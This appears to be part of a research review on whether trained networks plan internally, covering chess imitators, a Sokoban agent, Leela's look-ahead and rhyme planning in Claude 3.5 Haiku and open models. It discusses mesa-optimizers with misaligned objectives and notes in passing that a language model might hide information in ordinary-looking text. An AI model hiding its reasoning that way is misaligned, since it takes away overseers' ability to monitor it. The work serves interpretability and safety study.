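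This seems to conflict with the Maia result, possibly because Jacob and colleagues drew moves from a formula that keeps the search close to what people usually play. The improvement is also only about two percentage points, and programmers supplied the search. Their result shows that limited search helps describe human play, but not that a network trained to imitate people will learn to search.

Other work infers goals in a similar way. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people who search up to a limit, carry out a partial plan, and plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) also assumes a limited planner, and learns from a few demonstrations by looking for a compact explanation of what the demonstrator intended. In both, the designers chose in advance to explain behavior by planning.

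### Imitating weak and strong chess players

Networks without a search program have become good at predicting people's chess moves. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves, according to *CHSM8* (2026). An earlier network, Allie, predicted 55.7% on a different set of games. But Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, added a tree search to help Allie match its opponents' strength. The search ran longer where Allie predicted that a person would think longer. In games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, the gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' averaged only 49 rating points. Against opponents rated around 2500, the version with search matched their strength much better than the versions without it.

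*Matilda* (2026) likewise adds search to a network that imitates people, to model how strong players depart from typical human moves. So explicit search seems to help most with strong demonstrators, as we would expect from the argument about planning distance. These networks had either learned no equivalent search or learned one too weak to make the added search redundant.

Two studies examined the internal workings of such imitators. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) changed the player rating that Maia-3 receives as an input but not its weights. At each rating, he disabled the attention heads one at a time and measured how much a move's score changed. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers in the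 eight-layer network.

Maia-3 may look further ahead when it imitates stronger players, but a change in which learned patterns it uses would explain this result at least as well. The shift was no larger for puzzles with checkmate in three moves than for puzzles with checkmate in one, and the heads behind obvious blunders also moved deeper.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested whether Maia-2 encodes less information about a position when it imitates a weak player. They chose positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and the rating made almost no difference. Retraining only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the weights, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating group from 14.4% to 82.8%.

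A network that predicts a weak player's moves can therefore contain much of the information needed to play better than that player. The result does not show that the network searches, because the concepts describe the current board, and a network could recognize a threat without comparing moves.

### Simulating a planner and planning for oneself

A network that learned to reproduce a demonstrator's search might meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, but the objective of its search would be that of the person it was predicting. If Ann always heads for the north exit and Ben for the south exit, a network trained on both would search for the north exit when given Ann's name and the south exit when given Ben's. If Ben tends to give up early, the simulated search should too. A network that searched for ways to reach its own goal would keep that goal whichever name it received, and reaching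 it would not require copying Ben's mistakes.

It is harder to tell whether a network imitates its demonstrators or pursues their goal when they all share that goal. Nearly all chess players try to win, so a network that imitates strong players and a network that tries to win may choose the same moves. Asking for a weak player's move distinguishes them. Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating, even though it contains information that could support a better move, as one would expect from a predictor.

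Reinforcement learning after imitation could change this, because it rewards success and so removes the reason to copy mistakes. If imitation has already produced a simulated planner, reinforcement learning would not have to build a search from nothing and might only have to redirect the planner. That would weaken the objection that gradient descent cannot reach a search by small steps. Jiao and colleagues showed that changing only one layer can turn a predictor of weak moves into a much better player, although they recovered chess knowledge and not a planner.

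## Planning found inside a network that plays Sokoban

The chess predictors learned from people's moves, so any search inside them might only reproduce those people's planning. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned from reward alone, with no demonstrations to copy, and researchers have traced much of the computation that leads to its moves.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure becomes obvious. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area.

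*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The version that later researchers examined most closely, DRC(3,3), has 1.29 million weights and is named for its three layers and three runs per move. Each layer holds 32 grids of activations, called *channels*, with the same layout as the board. A layer updates each square mainly from the squares next to it, so most information travels one square per layer. The activations carry over from one move to the next, which lets the network continue an unfinished computation while the player walks.

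### Evidence from behavior

Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They judged planning by behavior and looked for three abilities: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra time.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three networks with a built-in structure for planning solved between 56% and 84%. When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes to as many as seven, the success rate fell by only 3.5%. After they trained the network on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move.

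Researchers tested whether extra time helps the network by holding the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same board. These *thinking steps* raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the board-shaped grids did not improve.

The gain shows that the network had not finished computing when it would normally have moved, but that computation may not have been a search, since a network can also improve its answer step by step without searching.

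### Plans drawn on the board

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for plans in its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave, or that no box would leave again. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter, if ever. Each probe had only 160 weights and saw only the activations for that one square, yet both far outperformed probes trained on the raw puzzle.

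When the predictions are drawn as arrows, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive runs of the layers, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several can grow at once. Existing routes can also change. In one level, the arrows first led a box into a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. A few runs later, they followed a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, two routes ended at the same target until one of them switched to a free target.

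Bush and colleagues interpreted these changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans. They tested this further by altering the walls during play. The arrows moved to a detour when a new wall blocked a planned route, but when removing a wall opened a shortcut, they moved to it in only some levels.

They also built levels in which the obvious first push seals a corridor that the player needs to enter later. To avoid the mistake, the network had to work backward from the far end of the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels immediately when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two thinking steps to reach that rate with ten squares and three with fourteen. A search would produce this pattern, but so would any process that passes information from square to square, because the information has further to travel in a longer corridor.

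Bush and colleagues also used the probes' vectors to edit the network's plan. They designed 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level using the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for vectors from untrained probes. The network therefore uses the plan that the probes detect.

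### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and examined it on standard hard levels, which require more foresight than the handmade ones. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They then edited the activations at single steps and counted how often the next move changed as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score) | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
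|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the player will go | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's detections that are right with the share of cases it detects. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if at least one alternative worked without leaving a box obviously stuck. It is much higher for box directions because edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end often failed. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

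The low score for the player's path seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' 98.8%. The scores probably differ because the player's path matters only between pushes. During a push, the box plan determines where the player goes. Bush and colleagues edited the player's path in levels where the player first had to walk to the boxes, whereas the standard levels mix walking and pushing.

A network without recurrence can also form a long-range plan that a probe can read. Taufeeque and colleagues trained such a network, which computes each move from scratch in a single forward pass. A probe could predict about 80% of the network's box moves 50 steps ahead. But the plan did not improve from one move to the next, and the network solved 59% of the medium levels, compared with 77% for the DRC.

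### Walking in circles

The DRC sometimes moves its player in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that training had reinforced this "pacing" because it gives the network time to improve its plan before a push it cannot undo.

Most of the circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at similar times in other games. During circles, the score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles.

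In another test, the researchers replaced each circle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. They also retrained the network with the option of standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the player stood still instead of circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

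These experiments strongly support the idea that pacing gives the network more time to plan, but they do not show that the network monitors its own thinking. A probe for whether the player was pacing had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always guessing yes. Training may have produced a simple tendency to keep walking until a plan to push a box is strong enough.

Taufeeque and colleagues had low confidence in their conclusion that the network does not search. They based it partly on finding no competing plans held at the same time and no separate values for them. A probe on the whole board could predict the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but probably by counting the squares the player would step on. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search program. This weak relation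 is little evidence against search, because different levels could be hard for a search that extends many routes at once.

### How the network builds a route

In their later study of path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced most of this guesswork with an analysis of the weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store planned movements. In a channel for "right", a high activation at a square means a box there will go right. Some channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store later moves, which allows two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

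They tested these labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Doing this to the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the difference is not mainly due to the number of channels.

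Let $p_d(s)$ be the strength of the plan to push a box in direction $d$ from square $s$. Without the turns and some details of the layers, the update works roughly like this:

$$p_d(s) \leftarrow g\Big(e_d(s) + \alpha\,p_d(s-d) + \beta\,p_d(s+d) - \gamma\sum_{d'\neq d} p_{d'}(s)\Big).$$

Here $s-d$ and $s+d$ are the squares just behind and just ahead, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive weights.

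The term $e_d(s)$ is computed from the picture of the board and starts the routes by activating squares beside boxes and targets. The $\alpha$ term extends a route forward and the $\beta$ term extends it backward, since a box that goes right from one square arrives at the next, where it can go right again. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 6. The $e_d(s)$ term activates "right" on squares 1 and 5. One update adds squares 2 and 4, and another adds square 3, which connects the two halves.

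Similar connections link the channels for different directions and let a route turn. They are weaker than the connections for going straight, so a route normally turns only when it cannot continue straight. Other connections copy the finished box route into channels for the player's path, from which the network extracts the next move.

The board term is negative at obstacles and keeps routes from growing past their targets. The connections that extend a route also carry these negative values, so a wall weakens activation at the squares leading up to it. In one large level, a route grew backward from the target, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activation then spread back along the failed branch until a different turn became stronger, and the new branch reached the box.

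When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route through it. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at places where a planned route was about to lose strength beside a square with negative activation. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

The last term in the formula makes directions compete. If a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down, both routes appear at first. Each suppresses the other on the square they share, and a slight advantage for one route grows until only that route remains. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This corrects their earlier result by showing that the network holds competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

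Four more networks, trained from different random weights, developed similar path channels and extension connections, and most showed the same pattern of competition. In the main network, this competition appeared within the first 1% of training.

### A level sixteen times larger

The mechanism also explains a failure on larger boards. The network was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer walls. Replacing its output layer with a small substitute lets the same recurrent layers run on larger boards, but routes there faded after 10 to 15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network solved a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed to solve. The main text of their paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix attributes the success to 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

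The researchers used the account of the mechanism to choose a repair that worked, which is good evidence for the account. The result also shows how closely the learned procedure fits the training boards. A hand-written search would take longer on a larger board, but its routes would not weaken with distance as the network's do.

### Search, heuristics or a mesa-optimizer

Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as resembling parallel bidirectional search, because it extends many routes at once from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues' first study favored iterative refinement by heuristics. Their later study lists four components of a search algorithm and finds something like each of them in the network:

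| Component | Counterpart in the network |
|---|---|
| Representation of states | Boxes, targets and planned moves, stored square by square |
| Model of what actions do | Connections that extend a route to the next square, with negative values at obstacles |
| Rule for what to explore | Straight ahead before turning, from boxes and targets at once |
| Value for choosing a plan | Strength of the path activations |

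The last row is the most doubtful. Path strength acts like a value when directions compete, but it does not track route length, even though training penalized every step.

The network normally prefers short routes because they connect first, and the first route to connect then suppresses the rest. The researchers tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they set the network's starting activations so that each route was two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short, it chose the shorter one.

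The fact that the network doesn't measure route length is not a good reason to deny that it searches. A program that explores a maze evenly in all directions also finds the shortest route without measuring any routes, because it reaches the nearest exit first. The network generates candidate routes, weakens those that run into obstacles and settles on one, which fits a broad definition of search. It fits the stricter definition in the first study less well, because path strength predicts little about a plan beyond whether it connects.

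The network seems to search for individual routes but rely on learned heuristics to combine them into a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch between boxes. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and in one level the player tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

A mesa-optimizer also needs an objective represented inside it. *Pacing outside the box*, an earlier post about work at the research group FAR AI, called the network a mesa-optimizer but warned that it might not behave like a utility maximizer. In the 2026 revision of the path channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say that their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They present the network as a *model organism*, a simple example to use for studying mesa-optimizers.

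The claim is reasonable if connecting boxes to targets counts as the objective and path strength as the network's representation of it. But this is a weak standard. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network that marks dead ends until only the route between two points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network handles a much harder task, but its goal is also built into the connections that start routes at boxes and targets. A convincing test would replace that goal with a different one and check whether the rest of the network works toward it.

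Taufeeque and colleagues count the missing penalty per step as a difference between the network's objective and the one it was trained on. In ordinary play the difference is mostly harmless, because the shorter route usually connects first. The longer route connected first in their experiment only because they had given it a head start.

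## Chess networks that play without a search program

In Sokoban nothing moves unless the player moves it, so a network can build a route square by square. A chess player also has to consider the opponent's replies, and the strongest chess engines do this with a hand-written search. Networks that play well without such a search either search internally or have learned rules that work better in chess than most people expected.

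### Training on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network can learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, on every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move to estimate the chance of winning. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move values, which a single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to compute.

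They then trained transformers to predict these values. The network receives a position $s$ and a move $a$, and outputs probabilities for 128 ranges of winning chance. The average of these is its estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on every legal move, of which there are typically about 30, and takes the best:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat Q(s,a).$$

The evaluation of each move is amortized, but the program still chooses a move by explicitly comparing the evaluations, which some people would call a search one move deep. The program never generates the positions that could follow.

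The largest network has 270 million weights in 16 layers. The ratings below are for blitz (fast games) on Lichess.

| | Network | Stockfish, 50 ms per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rating against people | 2895 | not tested |
| Rating against bots | 2299 | 2713 |
| Puzzles solved | 95.4% | 99.8% |

In games against bots, Stockfish's Elo rating is 414 points higher than the network's, which corresponds to an expected score of about 92% for Stockfish when the two play each other. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's rating is so much higher against people. People resign lost games, while bots play on. People and bots rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

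Memorized positions cannot explain these scores. Only about 133 of the 10,000 puzzle positions (1.33%) appear in the training data, but the network solved about 9,540. In ordinary test games the overlap was 14.7%, mostly in the opening. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. But a very large set of rules about threats and piece placement might produce the same estimates.

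Some evidence suggests that the network depends on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its play drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The pieces move as usual, so a search program could still work out the consequences of moves. Millidge expected this kind of weakness in amortized players.

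Part of the gap to Stockfish comes from how Ruoss and colleagues set up the problem. The network does not receive the game's history, so it cannot detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition. They also labeled all of Stockfish's forced wins 100%, so the network cannot distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. As a result, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. The researchers added a check for repetition, and in overwhelmingly won positions they used Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves.

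It is unclear whether larger networks would close the rest of the gap. When the researchers varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping the number of weights fixed, puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Extra layers would give a learned search more steps, but here they also made each layer narrower, so the test is weak evidence on whether the network uses its layers to search. The gap shows that the network has not fully reproduced its teacher's search, but not whether it runs a rougher search of its own or none at all.

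### Stronger networks with less computation

Later networks have surpassed ChessBench's. *Chessformer* describes one with 191 million weights that learned from games played by Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero's network, it outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of the result, so it can play without search either by taking its most probable move after one forward pass or by evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the move that leads to the best one.

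| Network | Forward passes per move | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 270 million weights | One per legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, most probable move | One | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, best resulting position | One per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

A network can play at this level without scoring every legal move separately. The newer network runs once for each move it plays, and it has a higher rating than ChessBench's while using less than a fiftieth of the computation.

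In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained this network further by having it play against itself without search. Its accuracy on a larger set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its rating rose by at most about 17 points. They call such networks master-level rather than use the common label "grandmaster", because the evidence from games against people consists of online blitz and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

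Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. When *CHSM8* rated ChessBench's networks in games against Stockfish, the one with 136 million weights reached 2584 and the one with 270 million reached 2505, although the larger network had originally been rated higher.

### Future moves in Leela's activations

None of these scores shows how a network chooses a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They removed the search program and studied only the network's move probabilities after one forward pass. The network has a separate residual stream for each square. It computes a move's score from the final activations at the piece's starting square and the square where it lands (the target square).

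They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. To find positions where simple rules were likely to fail, they discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve, then kept the remaining ones that Leela solved. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

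The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

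In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. About two thirds of the way through the network, the target square of the third move became unusually important. Patching it reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55. In the last layers, the first move's target square mattered most.

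Jenner and colleagues then looked for the components that carry this information. One attention head often copied information from the third move's target square to the first move's, apparently making the result of the future move available when choosing the present one. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights of this kind in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect.

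Other heads attend along the paths that knights, bishops or rooks can take. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece lowered the log odds of Leela's move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move.

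The third line of evidence is a probe. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ as a possible target for the third move by

$$h_y^\top M h_{t_1},$$

where $h_y$ holds the activations at square $y$ and $M$ is a matrix of trained weights. The highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

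Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead in difficult tactical positions. The interventions disrupted a future move but, unlike the edits in Sokoban, did not replace it with another to test whether Leela followed the new plan. The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues note that they examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares lines.

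### Seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network's look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probe accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, though still higher than for a random network.

The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from the fifth move. It responded most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to and the player's next move went elsewhere. It responded to this pattern whether the pattern began with the first move or a later one, which suggests that Leela reuses a procedure at different depths, as a search would. But the head mattered most in positions leading to checkmate. Another head mattered more in the other positions, and some types of puzzle did not depend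 strongly on any single head. Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The newer network's results on forced checkmates are consistent with look-ahead that weakens with distance. Miłosz and colleagues found that, before they trained it further, it solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. An exhaustive search would find every mate in four by looking seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and every mate in five by looking nine moves ahead. But the decline does not directly measure how far the network looks ahead, because longer solutions also give it more chances to make a mistake.

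### Comparing two lines of play

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. He patched the squares involved in each line. Disrupting the third move of line B often made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa.

This shows that the network can look ahead along two lines in the same forward pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them internally. Leela turns its scores $z$ into probabilities with softmax. If only A and B matter,

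$$P(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}.$$

If the two scores start equal and patching lowers $z_B$ by 1, $P(A)$ rises from 50% to 73%, even though nothing about line A has changed. The network could therefore evaluate each line separately, with the two compared only in this last formula. Cruz's finding that the attention head carries information back along each line independently fits this account.

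*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies the newer Leela network. It splits the network's computation into thousands of features, such as one that marks the squares an enemy rook defends, and measures how much each feature affected a given move. The 100 features that most influenced the network's most probable move overlapped by only 7% with the 100 that most influenced its second most probable move. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature behind one of the two moves changed later features behind the same move by 67% on average, but features behind the other move by less than 2%.

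Part of this separation probably comes from the network's design, which computes each move's score from only two squares. Still, the separation suggests that Leela evaluates several moves in parallel and picks the one with the highest score. This is search in the loose sense of evaluating candidate moves and choosing one. But none of these experiments found Leela using earlier evaluations to decide which lines to explore next, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

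Lin and colleagues also describe a position that the network evaluates wrongly. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which has no apparent bearing on the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They traced the error to the excessive influence of features concerned with defense.

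### Correct moves that later layers override

Errors of this kind are common. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a method called the *logit lens* to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They switched off all the layers after a chosen point and used the output layer to turn the activations at that point into move probabilities. This gave them a separate chess player for each layer, with ratings of 351 at the input, 1082 after eleven of the fifteen layers, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 after the last.

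The players improved with depth, but in many puzzles a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output ranked another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been made, so the network could complete the solution once the first move was played.

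A middle layer might get a puzzle right by luck, since weak players often like checks and captures and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. The researchers therefore repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the cases where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was still first after the fourteenth layer, setting the single attention weight between the two target squares to zero removed the move from first place 29.9% of the time. So the network was looking ahead in these positions, and in some of them the correct move's lead depended on it.

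In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still first after the attention heads of the last layer had run, and only the final MLP displaced it. The replacement was usually a quiet move. To find out what had changed, the researchers took measures of safety and threat from an old version of Stockfish and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would improve them:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\left[c(s_m)-c(s)\right].$$

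Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ assigns to move $m$, $s_m$ is the position after that move, and $c$ is a measure such as the safety of the player's king. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

If learned caution was overriding the solutions, reducing it should bring them back. The researchers used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to compute a direction in the activations that reduces the emphasis on the opponent's threats. When they added this direction after the fourteenth layer, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129, which raised its accuracy from 88.6% to about 92%. Adding random directions had much less effect.

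This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that every recovered solution came from look-ahead, because a push toward aggressive moves helps in any puzzle that requires a sacrifice. With the same intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Solving more puzzles does not necessarily make a network a better player, either. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy rose to 96.8% but its rating fell by 258 points.

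Caution is presumably right in most positions, since the last layer adds about 600 rating points overall. To test whether the training objective was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Training would therefore have reinforced the solution if such positions had come up, but they were probably too rare to change a tendency that usually works.

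In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the game's result was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A program that evaluated the position after each legal move would use these estimates, which may partly explain why that method solves more puzzles in the Chessformer tests. Leela's usual search also uses them, and finds the forgotten solutions when given enough time.

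Jenner and colleagues showed that look-ahead influences Leela's moves, but it is only one influence on a move's final score. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the output would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. Finding a search inside a network therefore would not establish that the network always acts on the result.

Further training can change which influence determines the network's move, within limits. In 71% of the puzzle positions that the newer network got wrong, it ranked the correct move second. After Miłosz and colleagues trained it by self-play, it solved about 29% of those positions. It solved none of the positions where it had initially given the correct move a probability below 5%, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a move only if the network sometimes plays it.

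## Planning inside language models and search written out as text

Leela chooses a chess move in one forward pass, but a language model runs a pass for every token. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge therefore separated two places where a learned optimizer could form. The first is inside a single pass, where he thought a powerful optimizer would have difficulty forming because a pass has a fixed length and doesn't support the branching that a tree search needs. The second is across passes, where the text serves as memory because later passes read the tokens that earlier passes wrote. The model might hide extra information in ordinary-looking text, or its designers might give it a scratchpad for intermediate work.

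Attention also connects forward passes, because the computation at a later token can use activations from earlier tokens. A plan can therefore persist without being written down. But this information only moves up through the layers. The output of layer 20 at one token can reach layer 21 and above at later tokens, but never layer 5. A result can return to the first layer only through a written token, so a model with 40 layers cannot carry out a chain of more than 40 dependent layer steps without writing one.

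### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence of a plan in the activations comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this line without planning ahead, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

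To find out, they trained a *transcoder*, a substitute for the model's MLPs that breaks their computation into features, most of which are inactive on any given input. Theirs had 30 million features, many of which represented recognizable concepts. They then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some of the important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At that point, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word.

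When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead and dropped the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. In another test, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the "green" version read "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

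The model's representation of the plan affects what it writes, and two candidates are active at once, as in the Sokoban network. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several possibilities, but they did not show that it compares them, for instance by working out how a line would go with each word. "Rabbit" may simply be more active because the first line mentions a carrot. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.

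### Rhyme planning in other models

Later studies disagree about how common this is. The broadest, *What's the plan?*, covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers computed steering vectors from the average difference between two sets of lines, such as those that rhyme with "sick" and those that rhyme with "pain". Adding such a vector at the last word of the first line shifted the rhyme in every model.

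They also tested whether the middle of a line sets up its rhyme, by deleting the first line and the last word and having the model complete the ending. Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" easy to guess. All the models reproduced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

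Steering at the last word is weak evidence of an early choice, though. That word determines the rhyme, so steering there would also affect a model that attends to the word only when producing the rhyme. Steering at the line break is a better test, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

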